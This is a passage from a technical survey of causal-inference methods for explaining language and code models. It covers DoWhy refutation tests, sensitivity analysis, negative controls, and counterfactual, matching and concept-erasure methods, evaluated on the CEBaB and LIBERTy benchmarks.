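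*Refuting Effect Estimates*, a guide from PyWhy, the project that maintains DoWhy, describes passing tests such as the random-cause, placebo and subset tests as necessary for a good estimator. An estimator fails a test if the result differs from the expected one with a p-value below 0.05. The tests are therefore easier to pass with little data, because even a large difference may not be statistically significant.

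The hidden-cause test has no such pass mark, and its result depends on how strong the simulated cause is. For a yes-or-no treatment, the strength can be the probability that the hidden cause reverses the treatment. According to PyWhy's *dowhy.causal_refuters package*, if the analyst does not choose a strength, the library tries a range between the strengths of the weakest and strongest measured confounders.

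### The results for do_code

These are three of the effects on cross-entropy that Palacio and colleagues tested:

| Treatment and explained model | Estimate | Random cause | Hidden cause | Placebo | Subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs, GPT-2 | −0.0002 | −0.0002 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 | −0.0002 |
| Removing comments, GPT-2 | 0.0026 | 0.0015 | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0016 |
| Type II clones, recurrent network | 0.629 | 0.630 | 0.295 | Not run | Not run |

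The researchers call the estimate for bugs robust. The estimate barely changes, but the placebo result is half its size, so it is hard to distinguish from noise. An estimate this close to zero is also unlikely to fail a placebo test. The researchers give no confidence intervals for these effects, so readers cannot tell how large an effect the analysis might have missed.

The researchers are right to call the estimate for comments unstable, because adding random numbers reduced it by about 40% when it should have made no difference. They mention a shortage of data as one possible reason, but they conclude that hidden confounders are influencing the estimate. The random-cause test can't show this, because the added numbers are unrelated to any real confounder.

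The matching is a more likely explanation, because an extra variable slightly changes every propensity score, which can change which examples the method pairs. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Garryyeva and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Software Empirical Studies with Structural Causal Models*, report a similar case in a comparison of prompts for GPT-3. Matching gave an effect of 0.0042, which rose to 0.0090 when they added a random cause. Stratification and weighting gave about 0.0090 with and without the random cause.

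For type II clones, where the treatment is the edit distance between two nearly identical methods, the simulated hidden cause reduced the estimate by 53% for one model, from 0.629 to 0.295, and by about half for the other two. Palacio and colleagues say that the test "showed stability", although this result does not meet their own criterion that the new estimate should be close to the original. The effect stays positive and fairly large, but they do not state how strong the simulated cause was, so it is unclear whether a plausible confounder could remove the rest.

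They did not run the other two tests on clones, citing limited data. That may explain the omission for the 666 type II methods, but it is less convincing for the 8,097 type III methods, since they ran all four tests on the 6,664 methods in the comments testbed.

The estimate for type II clones also depends heavily on the causal graph. Using the number of subwords as an instrument, instead of adjusting for confounders, reduced the effect from 0.629 to 0.0008 for the recurrent network and to just under 0.002 for the other two models. An instrument can estimate the effect for a different subset of methods, but that is unlikely to explain an 800-fold difference, so at least one of the graphs is probably wrong.

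The tests do not show which one, because adding a random common cause leaves both estimates almost unchanged. In its simplest form, an instrumental estimate does not adjust for confounders, so adding one does not affect it. The instrument was a doubtful choice to begin with, so the low estimate does not refute the high one. But the published finding that type II clones affect cross-entropy relies on the high estimate, and therefore on a causal graph that the tests have not confirmed.

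### How a wrong estimate passes

In the earlier example of long and short methods, the ATE of a bug is 0.10 bits, but an analyst who ignores length gets 0.76. This wrong estimate passes three of the four tests:

- **Random cause:** A coin flip for each method is unrelated to bugs and to loss, so adjusting for it leaves the estimate at 0.76.
- **Subset:** A random subset has about the same mix of methods, so the estimate is still about 0.76.
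- **Placebo:** If the analyst shuffles the bug labels, about half the methods in each group are long. The two groups have the same average loss, and the estimate falls to zero.

The placebo test does not detect the problem because shuffling also breaks the link between bugs and length. Sharma and Kiciman describe the test as an attempt to refute the whole analysis, including the causal graph, but it cannot reveal a missing confounder.

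*Who cuts emissions, who turns up the heat?* (2025), a study of home energy efficiency, repeats the shuffling 1,600 times and compares the real estimate with the resulting distribution. This is a good test of whether chance could have produced the estimate. In the code example, 0.76 would be far outside the distribution simply because buggy methods have a higher loss, whether or not the bugs are the reason.

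In the GPT-3 study, two estimates of the effect of changing the prompt passed the placebo and random-cause tests, although one was implausible. The control prompt gave the model part of a method to complete, and another prompt gave it only the method's signature (its name and parameters). The outcome was the normalised edit distance between the generated code and the real code, which averaged 0.048 with the control prompt and 0.057 with the signature. Adjusting for features of the code gave an effect of 0.009. Using features of the prompt, such as its number of words, as instruments gave 0.14, which is implausible because it is more than twice the average distance under either prompt.

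The number of words is not a valid instrument here, because it depends on the researchers' choice of prompt rather than influencing that choice. For a third prompt, the instrumental estimate was again 0.14, but it fell to about 0.036 with a random cause, and the placebo gave 0.035. The estimate therefore failed both tests, although Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues describe the placebo effects as almost zero throughout.

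*Empirically assessing the plausibility of unconfoundedness in observational studies* (2024) recounts Pearl's argument that no test for confounding can be sufficient, because nobody can verify that a list of possible confounders is complete. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (2026) uses DoWhy's tests and notes that passing them makes it less likely that the estimate is an artefact of the particular subset of data or of random variables, but does not prove that the effect is causal.

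### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Simulating a single hidden cause can give results that are hard to interpret. *CauSec* (2026) simulates one for four tools that scan code for security flaws, using a cause that reverses treatments and outcomes with a strength of only 0.05. Two estimates kept their sign, but one went from −0.057 to 0.628 and another from 0.043 to −0.161. The paper treats these reversals as sensitivity to one particular scenario, not as statistically significant failures. A cause this weak should not move a stable estimate by almost 0.7, so the matching may again be part of the problem.

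*Sensitivity analysis* can instead calculate how strong a hidden confounder would need to be to explain away the estimate. In the simplest case,

bias = (effect of the confounder on the outcome) × (difference in the confounder between treated and untreated examples).

In the code example, being long adds an average of 1.1 bits to a method's loss, and 80% of buggy methods are long compared with 20% of correct ones. Ignoring length therefore causes a bias of 1.1 × 0.6 = 0.66 bits, which is the difference between the unadjusted estimate of 0.76 and the adjusted estimate of 0.10.

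The same formula applies to variables the analyst has not measured. Suppose that using an unfamiliar library adds 0.5 bits. If such libraries were 20 percentage points more common in buggy methods than in correct ones of the same length, that difference would account for the whole remaining effect of 0.10. An analyst who knows the code can judge whether that is plausible.

*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) introduced the *robustness value*. It is the share of the variation left unexplained by the measured variables that a hidden confounder would have to explain, in both treatment and outcome, to bring the estimate to zero. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026) reports a value of 1.31% for one estimate and about 74.8% for another, so the first is far more sensitive to hidden confounding.

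The analyst can judge whether a confounder of the required strength is likely by comparing its strength with that of measured variables, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) calls benchmarking. In the code example, a hidden confounder as strong as length would cause more than six times the bias needed to explain away the effect.

*Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) mentions another approach, which limits how much the odds of treatment can differ between two examples with the same measured features. If the limit is 2, one of two code methods of equal length could have up to twice the other's odds of containing a bug. The analyst raises the limit until the conclusion no longer holds.

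When the treatment is a property of a text, the hidden confounder may be information that an embedding leaves out. For this case, Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, derive the bound

|bias| ≤ σ ν C_Y C_D.

Here σ is the root mean square error in predicting the outcome from the treatment and the embedding, and ν is the root mean square of the weights in inverse propensity weighting. The analyst has to choose C_Y and C_D, which represent how much the missing information would add to the models of the outcome and of the weights. The robustness value in this version is the absolute value of the estimate divided by σν.

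In the code example, the weights are 1.25 and 5, which gives ν = 2.5. If σ is 0.2 bits, the robustness value is 0.10 / (0.2 × 2.5) = 0.2, so the estimate has the right sign as long as C_Y × C_D is below 0.2. Less overlap would make the estimate more fragile. If only 1% of long methods were correct and only 1% of short ones were buggy, ν would be about 10 and the robustness value would fall to about 0.05. A more detailed embedding usually reduces σ but increases ν, because it also predicts the treatment better.

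### Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the true effect is zero but the suspected bias would still appear. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for detecting bias this way. The control must have no causal connection with the treatment or outcome it is paired with, and it must have the same sources of bias as the variable it replaces. DoWhy's random placebo meets only the first condition.

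The term "placebo test" can be misleading. According to *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework*, some political scientists and economists use it to mean a check for an association that should be absent if the design's assumptions hold. This check is more demanding than shuffling the treatment, which removes the association even if the assumptions are false.

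GPT-2 reads code from left to right, so its loss on the lines before a bug can serve as a negative control, since the bug cannot affect it. If an analyst suspects that old code has more bugs and is also harder to predict, they can compare the loss on the lines before each bug with the loss on the opening lines of correct methods, adjusting for the same confounders as in the main analysis. If the estimated effect of bugs is 0.10 bits and the loss on the earlier lines already differs by 0.08 bits, most of the estimate is probably bias. This test would not work for a masked model, which also reads later lines.

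*Negative controls*, an earlier paper on the subject, points out that a negative control can miss confounding when two opposite biases cancel, and can show a difference without any confounding because of measurement error or selection. Bots and colleagues also advise researchers to decide beforehand which results they will count as zero.

### Measuring the effect directly

Researchers can often avoid these problems by running the model being explained on both versions of an input. Palacio and colleagues argue that experiments are impractical because researchers can neither make developers remove comments from a training corpus nor train hundreds of models. This is a good reason not to randomise the number of layers, but the effect of comments in a test input is much easier to measure, because a program can remove the comments.

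The analyst could remove the comments from a random half of the methods and compare the two halves. Running the model on every method with and without its comments is better, because differences between methods then cancel out. With the pairs in BuggyTB, the analyst could subtract one loss from the other without using propensity scores.

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues also had matched data, because they ran every code snippet with all three prompts. As in the masking experiments on code, there was no confounding to remove. Compared with the control prompt, the average edit distance was 0.0090 higher with one of the other two prompts and 0.0083 lower with the other. Weighting gave the same two figures, as expected when there is no confounding.

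The researchers conclude that confounders caused the observed differences and that the prompts had no statistically significant effect. But only the matching estimates support this, with p-values of 0.42 and 0.29. Weighting and stratification gave p-values of 0.001 for both comparisons.

Paired runs also make it easy to calculate a confidence interval. For n independent pairs whose differences have standard deviation s, the 95% interval is approximately

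mean difference ± 1.96 s / √n.

If 10,000 pairs have a mean difference of 0.10 bits and a standard deviation of 1 bit, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.08 to 0.12 bits. If methods from the same project resemble one another, this interval is too narrow, and the analyst can repeatedly resample whole projects instead of single methods to see how much the mean varies.

Intervals matter most for claims that a property has no effect. Intervals of −0.01 to 0.01 bits and −0.5 to 0.5 bits are both centred on zero, but only the first rules out a sizeable average effect. An interval accounts only for chance variation, however. If the analyst who ignored length collected more unpaired methods, the interval would narrow around 0.76, even though the true effect is 0.10.

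## Matching and edited representations as substitutes for rewriting

Suppose an analyst wants to know how a model would rate a restaurant review if the service had been better. Instead of rewriting the review, the analyst can use another review that praises the service, alter the model's internal encoding of the original, or train a second model to predict the first model's output after the change. These substitutes can be much faster than rewriting. In tests by Gat and colleagues, finding a similar review took 0.03 seconds, while having ChatGPT rewrite one took about 2.5 seconds.

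### Finding a similar text

*Matching* uses an existing text in place of the missing one. For a text x with concept value c, the analyst takes a set of candidates that all have the value c′, picks the one most similar to x, and computes

effect ≈ f(match) − f(x),

where f is the explained model. For the lobster review ("Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter"), Gat and colleagues give this match with good service: "A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service." Both reviews praise the food and the ambiance, and neither mentions noise. If a model predicts 3.2 stars for the first and 4.6 for the second, the estimated effect of better service is 1.4 stars. This includes the effect of replacing lobster with pizza, and of every other difference in wording.

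The matching estimate depends on how similarity is defined. One option is to predict each review's concept labels and choose at random among the candidates whose labels for the other concepts match the original review's. This controls for the labelled confounders, as long as the predicted labels are right. But there are 27 possible combinations of labels for food, ambiance and noise, and a small collection may have no review with the combination needed. Toker and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the predicted probabilities of all the labels, so there is always a nearest candidate.

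Labels don't record style or length. Suppose the model being explained has learned that long reviews tend to be negative. Even if length is unrelated to service, the reviews with good service in a small collection may happen to be longer. Matching on length as well as on the labels would remove this chance difference.

An embedding from a general-purpose language model captures some of these features but may weight them wrongly. The nearest neighbour of the lobster review could be another lobster review that praises the waiter and strongly criticises the decor. The embedding also reflects the treatment itself, so the search may tend to return reviews with only faint praise for the service, which would make the estimated effect too small.

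A third option is an embedding from a model fine-tuned on the same task as the model being explained. Toker and colleagues got their best results this way, and suggest that such a model learns which features matter for the task. However, fine-tuning may also place texts with the same label close together. The nearest review with good service would then tend to have the same star rating as the original, which would shrink the estimated effect towards zero. This could explain why a model fine-tuned on star ratings did no better than random matching in Gat and colleagues' tests, but not why fine-tuning worked well on Toker and colleagues' synthetic texts.

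### Training a space for matching

Gat and colleagues train an embedding specifically for matching. For each training review and each change of concept, they collect four kinds of text, which the embedding should rank by similarity to the original. For the lobster review and a change to good service, the ranking is:

| Rank | Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Counterfactual | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. |
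| 2 | Valid match | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. |
| 3 | Misspecified counterfactual | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. |
| 4 | Misspecified match | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. |

ChatGPT writes the counterfactuals. The misspecified ones change the wrong concept, in this case ambiance. The matches are real reviews, and a misspecified match differs from the original on at least one confounder.

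The training uses a *contrastive loss*, which is small when the original is closer to a "positive" text than to a "negative" one. With one text of each kind, it is

loss = −log [ exp(s₊/τ) / (exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)) ],

where s₊ and s₋ are the cosine similarities between the original's embedding and those of the positive and negative texts, and τ is 0.1. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, the loss is 0.13. If they are the other way round, it is 2.13.

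The four ranked kinds of text form six pairs, and the total loss has six terms. But the published formula repeats one pair and omits the comparison between valid and misspecified matches, probably because of a misprint.

The full ranking made little difference when the candidates were ordinary reviews. Gat and colleagues measured error as the distance between the estimated effects and the effects of human edits. The error was 0.65 with all four kinds of text and 0.66 or 0.67 after leaving out any one of them. Even an embedding trained without any of ChatGPT's rewrites had an error of 0.66.

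The differences appeared when the researchers added ChatGPT's misspecified counterfactuals to the candidates. The error was then 0.70 for the full method and 0.83 for a version trained without such texts. These near copies of the original are easily mistaken for good matches, but a normal collection of reviews would contain almost none.

Adding the human edits to the candidates reduced the error from 0.65 to 0.13. The embedding can therefore usually find a very good match when one exists, and most of the error without the edits comes from a lack of suitable candidates.

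### Averaging over several matches

An analyst can also average the predictions for the K most similar candidates. Any single match differs from the missing text in many incidental ways that raise or lower its prediction. If the resulting errors are independent across matches, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.6 stars, averaging nine matches reduces the standard deviation of the error to 0.2 stars.

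Each additional match is less similar to the original than the one before. For one explained model, Gat and colleagues found that the error fell until the number of matches, K, reached about 20 and then rose. At K = 100, it was about the same as with a single match. If every candidate were used as a match, the estimate would be the average prediction for all reviews with good service minus the prediction for the original, and would not control for any confounder.

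As with rewrites, averaging does not remove an error that all the matches share. Suppose expensive restaurants have better service, their customers write more formally, and the model being explained rates formal reviews higher. If the embedding ignores formality, most matches will be too formal, and the average will overestimate the effect of service.

### Training an encoder to forget

Feder and colleagues leave the text alone and change how the model encodes it. Their method, CausaLM, starts from BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers from which a classifier predicts a label. They train a second copy of this encoder to forget the treated concept by minimising

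L = L_mlm + L_nsp + L_cc − λ L_tc.

The first two terms are the losses on BERT's original training tasks, filling in hidden words and judging whether one sentence follows another. L_cc is the loss in predicting a *control concept*, a possible confounder that the encoder should keep representing. L_tc is the loss in predicting the treated concept. Because of the minus sign, training changes the encoder to make this prediction worse, while the small classifier that makes the prediction is trained to improve it. The constant λ sets the weight given to forgetting the treated concept.

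In one experiment, the treated concept was the use of adjectives in product and film reviews. The researchers hid all the adjectives and an equal number of other words, and L_tc measured how well a classifier could tell which hidden words were adjectives. The control task was to identify the parts of speech of the other words.

They then trained one sentiment classifier with the original encoder and another with the forgetful one, and ran both on the same unaltered texts. For each text, they added up the absolute differences between the two classifiers' probabilities for every class, then averaged these sums over all texts to estimate the effect. If forgetting moves a probability of 0.2 from positive to negative, the effect on that text is 0.4.

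To check the estimates, Feder and colleagues measured how the original classifier's predictions changed when they edited the texts. They deleted the adjectives from the reviews. For gender and race, they used 33,738 sentences built from 42 templates, such as "Sara feels excited as she walks to the gym", and swapped names and pronouns. Here the classifier predicted the person's mood. They also selected the data so that the concept was more or less strongly correlated with the label:

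| Concept | Correlation with label | Measured effect | CausaLM | INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 0.056 | 0.397 | 0.385 | Not run |
| Adjectives | 0.76 | 0.634 | 0.603 | Not run |
| Gender | 0.001 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Gender | 0.245 | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.437 |
| Race | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.046 | 0.591 |
| Race | 0.242 | 0.345 | 0.332 | 0.650 |

(INLP is a different way of removing a concept, described below.)

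CausaLM came close to the measured effect of adjectives, and it detected the large increase in the effect of race. But when race was almost uncorrelated with the label, its estimate was more than three times the measured effect, and the confidence intervals do not overlap, although Feder and colleagues say that the method performs well when the true effect is near zero. The outputs of two separately trained classifiers will always differ a little, and absolute differences cannot cancel out, so the method is unlikely to estimate zero even for a concept that has no effect.

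An experiment on topics suggests that this background disagreement can be large. The topic most characteristic of film reviews made up about 28% of a typical film review but only 0.2% of a typical review of kitchen appliances. When topic and label had little correlation, CausaLM estimated the topic's effect as 0.207 on film reviews and 0.147 on kitchen reviews. Training a model to forget a topic that is almost absent from kitchen reviews should hardly change its predictions for them, so much of both estimates may come from other differences between the classifiers. The researchers, however, take the higher figure for films as a sign that the method works.

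The researchers also tested what the encoder had forgotten, using a method that requires no edited texts. New classifiers could predict gender and adjectives from the forgetful encoder only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy on the control concepts was 2–10 percentage points lower than with the original encoder. These tests cover only the concepts the analyst thought of, and the encoder may have lost others.

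### Projecting a concept out

*Linear erasure* removes a concept from an existing encoding without retraining the encoder. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict the concept from the encoding h. If w is the direction that the classifier uses, scaled to length 1, the edited encoding is

h′ = h − (w · h) w.

For example, if the encoding is h = (3, 4) and the classifier's direction is w = (1, 0), removing the part of h along w gives h′ = (0, 4). Another direction may still predict the concept, so the analyst trains a new classifier on the edited encodings and repeats the removal. LEACE, a later method, calculates the erasure with a formula instead of repeated training.

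Erasure can leave enough information for a nonlinear model to recover the concept. It can also remove confounders, because they help predict the concept too, and INLP has no control task to protect them.

Feder and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why INLP overestimated the effects of gender and race so badly. It is probably not the whole explanation, since INLP estimated an effect of 0.591 for race even when race was almost uncorrelated with the label. Removing many directions may damage the encoding, which an analyst could check by removing the same number of random directions and measuring how much the predictions change. Feder and colleagues also used INLP's default classification algorithm, so some of the difference may come from the classifier.

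### Why removing a concept is not the same as changing it

CausaLM and linear erasure estimate what happens when the encoding no longer distinguishes between a concept's values, which differs from changing one value to another. Suppose a direction in the encoding has the value +1 for sentences about men and −1 for sentences about women, and each unit adds 0.1 to the predicted probability of anger. Changing the person in a sentence from a man to a woman lowers the probability by 0.2. Erasing the direction sets its value to 0 for every sentence, which lowers the probability by 0.1 for sentences about men and raises it by 0.1 for sentences about women.

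Feder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot change a concept's value, but point out that its estimates for gender and race were close to the effects of swapping names and pronouns. In the simple example, though, a perfect erasure would give only half the effect of a swap. The agreement may therefore be partly luck, because background disagreement between the classifiers may have inflated estimates that should have been smaller.

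Toker and colleagues used LEACE only on synthetic medical posts, where they treated erasing a symptom as equivalent to the patient not having it. Even there, the equivalence is doubtful. If the value along the erased direction is +1 for posts that mention a headache and −1 for posts that don't, the projection sets it to 0, which corresponds to neither.

An encoding edited to lie halfway between male and female may not match any that real text produces. The explained model learned to classify encodings of real sentences, in which "he" or "she" usually makes the gender clear. Its output for the edited encoding may be an arbitrary extrapolation, and therefore poor evidence of how it treats men and women. Gat and colleagues warn that interventions on internal representations can create such implausible states unless researchers control them carefully.

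CausaLM reduces this problem by training a new classifier on the forgetful encodings, but it then compares two models. If adjectives and verbs both reveal a reviewer's opinion, the new classifier can learn to rely more on the verbs. Its predictions may then be close to the original classifier's, even if the original relied heavily on adjectives.

### Surrogates trained on changed texts

Wu and colleagues train a second model, a *Causal Proxy Model*, to imitate the explained model on both original and changed inputs. The proxy starts as a copy of the explained model. One part of the training loss makes it match the explained model's output on an original review. The other makes it predict the explained model's output on a changed version of the review without seeing that version.

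The surrogate's input must still specify which change to make. In the simpler design, the researchers add a special token to the original review, such as one that stands for "service becomes positive". Given the lobster review with this token, the surrogate learns to output what the explained model outputs for the version with the friendly waiter. To explain the prediction for a new review, the analyst adds the token, runs the surrogate, and subtracts the explained model's prediction for the original review from the surrogate's output.

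The second design reserves part of the surrogate's internal encoding for each concept (192 numbers per concept in the version for BERT). While the surrogate processes the lobster review, the researchers replace the numbers for service with those from any other review that praises the service. They then train the surrogate to match the explained model's output for the edited lobster review. The surrogate has to use the new numbers to represent service because they are its only information about the change. Unlike erasure, this gives the concept a definite new value, and the surrogate learns to handle the resulting encodings.

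The separation between concepts is imperfect. Wu and colleagues took a review that complained of loud music and praised the waiters and the pasta, and traced which words affected the prediction through each part of the encoding. "Loud" had the strongest negative influence through the noise part, and "friendly" and "waiter" had strong positive influences through the service part. But "delicious", which describes the pasta, also had an influence through the service part.

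Training a surrogate requires many pairs of original and changed texts. Wu and colleagues used either 19,684 pairs with human edits or 74,574 pairs in which the "changed" text was another review with the same labels for every aspect except the treated one. The second kind of pair is a match, so a surrogate trained on these pairs learns roughly the average prediction over many matches, including their errors. If the matched reviews with good service tend to be more formal, the surrogate's estimate of the effect of service will include the effect of formality. Human edits gave better results, but few datasets have them.

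More data alone does not seem to explain the surrogates' success. When Wu and colleagues added the same changed texts to the training data of an S-learner, which predicts the explained model's output from the four aspect labels, its estimates hardly improved. The S-learner treated these texts as extra reviews, while the surrogates learned how the output changes between the original and changed text in each pair.

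Wu and colleagues propose using the surrogate in place of the explained model because it predicts ratings about equally well. This would remove the mismatch between the model that makes the predictions and the one that explains them. The explanations could still be inaccurate, because the surrogate's output for a review with an added token can differ from its output for a review that a person has rewritten.

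### What each method requires

| | Access to the explained model | Labels and data | Cost of one explanation | Control of confounders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Outputs only | Treatment labels for the candidates; confounder labels for some methods | A search and a run of the model on each text | Those that the labels or the embedding capture |
| CausaLM | Its encoder and training data | Labels for the treated and control concepts | A run of each classifier | Only the chosen control concepts |
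| INLP and LEACE | Its internal encodings | Labels for the treated concept | A projection and a run of the classifier | None |
| Causal Proxy Model | Outputs; Wu and colleagues also copy its weights | Thousands of edited or matched pairs | A run of each model | Those that the pairs hold fixed |

These figures exclude training. CausaLM needs a new encoder for each treated concept. Causal Proxy Models require training a separate surrogate for each explained model, which Gat and colleagues consider a major disadvantage. Their own method needs an embedding for each treated concept, but the same matches work for any explained model, so an analyst comparing ten classifiers can search once and run all ten on the same pairs of texts. Matching also scales well to many texts, taking 0.27 seconds to explain 100 predictions, compared with about four minutes for ChatGPT's rewrites.

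## How accurate the estimates are

Matching is much faster than rewriting, but it is useful only if its estimates are accurate. Researchers can check an estimate when they have two texts that differ in one concept. They run the explained model on both texts and subtract one output from the other to get the reference effect. They then give an explanation method only the original text and the intended change, and compare its estimate with the reference effect.

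### Distance from the reference effect

For a classifier, the reference r and the estimate e are both lists with one number per class. Abraham and colleagues compare them in three ways:

- **L2 distance:** ‖r − e‖, the straight-line distance between the two lists.
- **Cosine distance:** 1 − (r · e) / (‖r‖ ‖e‖), which depends only on direction.
- **Norm difference:** | ‖r‖ − ‖e‖ |, which depends only on size.

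Suppose that making the food worse changes a review's probabilities of positive, neutral and negative by −0.5, +0.1 and +0.4. Three possible estimates would score as follows:

| Estimate | L2 | Cosine | Norm difference | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3, 0, +0.3 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| −0.05, +0.01, +0.04 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| +0.5, −0.1, −0.4 | 1.30 | 2 | 0 | 1.10 |

The second estimate has a perfect cosine distance even though it is ten times too small, and the third has a perfect norm difference even though it points in exactly the opposite direction. Gat et al. and Toker et al. therefore summarise each method by the mean of the three distances, which is called the error in I-CaCE benchmarks. The best possible error is zero.

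The mean can be misleading when the true effect is close to zero. The direction of a tiny effect may depend on incidental wording, so the cosine distance can be large even if the estimate is off by very little.

### Ranking concepts in the right order

Some methods give importance scores in arbitrary units, so the distance between a score and a change in probability is meaningless. An analyst can still check whether the scores rank the concepts correctly. Toker and colleagues' *order-faithfulness* score does this for two concept changes to the same text. It subtracts one reference effect from the other, does the same for the two estimates, and counts how many entries have the same sign in both differences.

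For example, suppose worse service would change the predicted probabilities for the same review by −0.2, 0 and +0.2. Subtracting these from the reference effects of food gives −0.3, +0.1 and +0.2. If the same subtraction on a method's estimates gives −0.2, −0.05 and +0.25, two of the three signs agree and the score is 2/3. Multiplying all the estimates by ten would not change the score.

Guessing at random which of two changes has the larger effect on a class would score 0.5 on average, so a score near 0.5 means the explanation carries almost no information about that order. The score weights every comparison equally, so ranking effects of 0.50 and 0.49 in the wrong order lowers it as much as doing so for effects of 0.50 and 0.01.

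### What the order-faithfulness theorem requires

The idea comes from Gat and colleagues, who define it for averages. A method is order-faithful if its expected score for one concept change exceeds its expected score for another exactly when the first change has the larger causal concept effect. They prove that explanations based on approximate counterfactuals always have this property. The proof assumes that

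f(approximate counterfactual) = f(true counterfactual) + ε, with E[ε] = 0.

Averaging over texts removes the error, so the expected estimate equals the true average effect, and the estimates are in the right order.

This assumption does nearly all the work. If the errors for two concept changes instead have averages b₁ and b₂, the expected difference between the estimates is

(CaCE₁ − CaCE₂) + (b₁ − b₂).

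Suppose better food raises the probability of a positive rating by 0.30 and better service raises it by 0.25. If a rewriter's polished prose adds 0.02 to both estimates, their order is still right. If the rewriter also makes the whole review warmer whenever it improves the service, and this adds another 0.08, service wrongly ranks above food. Ranking the concepts correctly therefore doesn't require E[ε] = 0, but the errors must at least be similar across concepts. The theorem gives no reason to expect this of a particular rewriter. The typo corrections that Reber and colleagues observed, for example, do not average to zero.

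The other half of the theorem concerns methods that use only the texts, the explained model's predictions and the treatment labels. For any such method, Gat and colleagues construct a second world in which a hidden confounder reverses the order of two effects but leaves the distribution of these data the same. The method gives the same explanation in both worlds, so it must be wrong in one of them. Matching on a general-purpose embedding also uses only these data, so it has the same problem unless its errors happen to average to zero.

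Even an unbiased method can rank effects badly for single texts. If the true effects are 0.30 and 0.25 and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the estimates are in the right order only about 57% of the time. The theorem therefore does not imply a high score on the text-by-text measure that Toker and colleagues use.

### CEBaB and the success of a simple baseline

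CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, was the first large benchmark of this kind for natural text. It starts from 2,299 reviews of 1,084 restaurants, which crowdworkers edited to produce a total of 15,089 texts. Almost 10,000 pairs of these texts differ in the label of a single aspect. The pairs are unevenly spread. The food label changes from negative to unmentioned in 1,316 pairs, but the noise label changes this way in only 208.

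All versions of a review are in the same data split, so no model can be trained on one version and tested on another. The researchers also made a training set with only one version of each review, because a model trained on several versions could learn the effects by comparing them. That would make the test too easy and unlike most real applications.

One study compared six established methods with a baseline that estimates the effect of changing a concept in a review. The baseline picks another review at random from those with the food, service, ambiance and noise labels that the original would have after the change. It did best overall when BERT predicted ratings on a five-star scale. Only two of the six methods equalled the best score on any of the three distance measures. INLP, which erases a concept from the model's encoding, equalled it on cosine distance. The other was the S-learner,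 a regression on the four labels.

The baseline did better partly because it had more information. The S-learner and the baseline both receive the new value of the concept and predicted labels for all four aspects. TCAV, ConceptSHAP (which divides credit for predictions among concepts) and CausaLM receive neither. Given a review that praises the food, they return the same estimate whether the praise is changed to a complaint or removed. The first change lowers BERT's predicted rating more than twice as much as the second, so the same estimate cannot be accurate for both. The comparison is a good reason not to use these three methods to predict the effect of a specific change, but weaker evidence about how well they measure a concept's general importance.

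### Generated counterfactuals take the lead

In 2023, Gat and colleagues tested rewriting by language models on CEBaB. They averaged the error over five explained models and 24 concept changes, first with a single counterfactual or match per text and then with ten:

| Method | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by T5, fine-tuned on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Rewriting by ChatGPT, with examples in the prompt | 0.30 | 0.28 |
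| Rewriting by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Gat and colleagues' trained matching | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Label-matching baseline | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with a general sentence embedding | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Matching with an embedding fine-tuned on star ratings | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random match with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was much more accurate than every kind of matching. Among the matching methods, using more matches helped about as much as choosing them better. Ten random matches gave an error of 0.54, close to the 0.52 from the single best match chosen with the trained embedding. The pool had only about 730 reviews, and fewer once the researchers restricted it to those with the new concept value, so a close match was often unavailable.

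The best rewriter was T5, a much smaller model than ChatGPT. The researchers had trained it on pairs of reviews and human edits from CEBaB, so it had learned how these crowdworkers edit. This gave it an advantage because the reference effects came from other edits by the same group. T5 may not be better at predicting what a diner would have written after a different meal.

Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets about five subjects, including feminism and climate change. GPT-4 rewrote the tweets to suggest a writer of a particular age, gender or job, and the models being explained predicted the writer's stance. Rewriting by ChatGPT again had the lowest average error, at 0.39, compared with 0.59 for the trained matching and 0.66 for random matches.

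This gives the earlier result only limited support. The researchers point out that GPT-4 also wrote the reference texts, so one OpenAI model was predicting the effect of edits made by another. Matching was also at a disadvantage because the researchers allowed only matches about a different subject, so a tweet about abortion might have to stand in for one about the climate.

The results on tweets also show why the mean error should be interpreted carefully. For the explained model on which the writer's traits had little effect, rewriting with one counterfactual had an L2 distance of 0.22, compared with 0.57 for random matches. The cosine distances were much closer, at 0.74 and 0.85. Rewriting correctly estimated that the effects were small but did not predict their direction well.

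### The opposite ranking on LIBERTy

Toker and colleagues published LIBERTy in January 2026. Its reference texts come from a structural causal model instead of human edits. It has three datasets (interviews with nurses, medical posts and job applications), and the researchers used it to explain five models. Averaged over all of these, the results for single texts were:

| Method | Error | Order score |
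|---|---|---|
| Matching with an embedding fine-tuned on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Label matching | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching with a general sentence embedding | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
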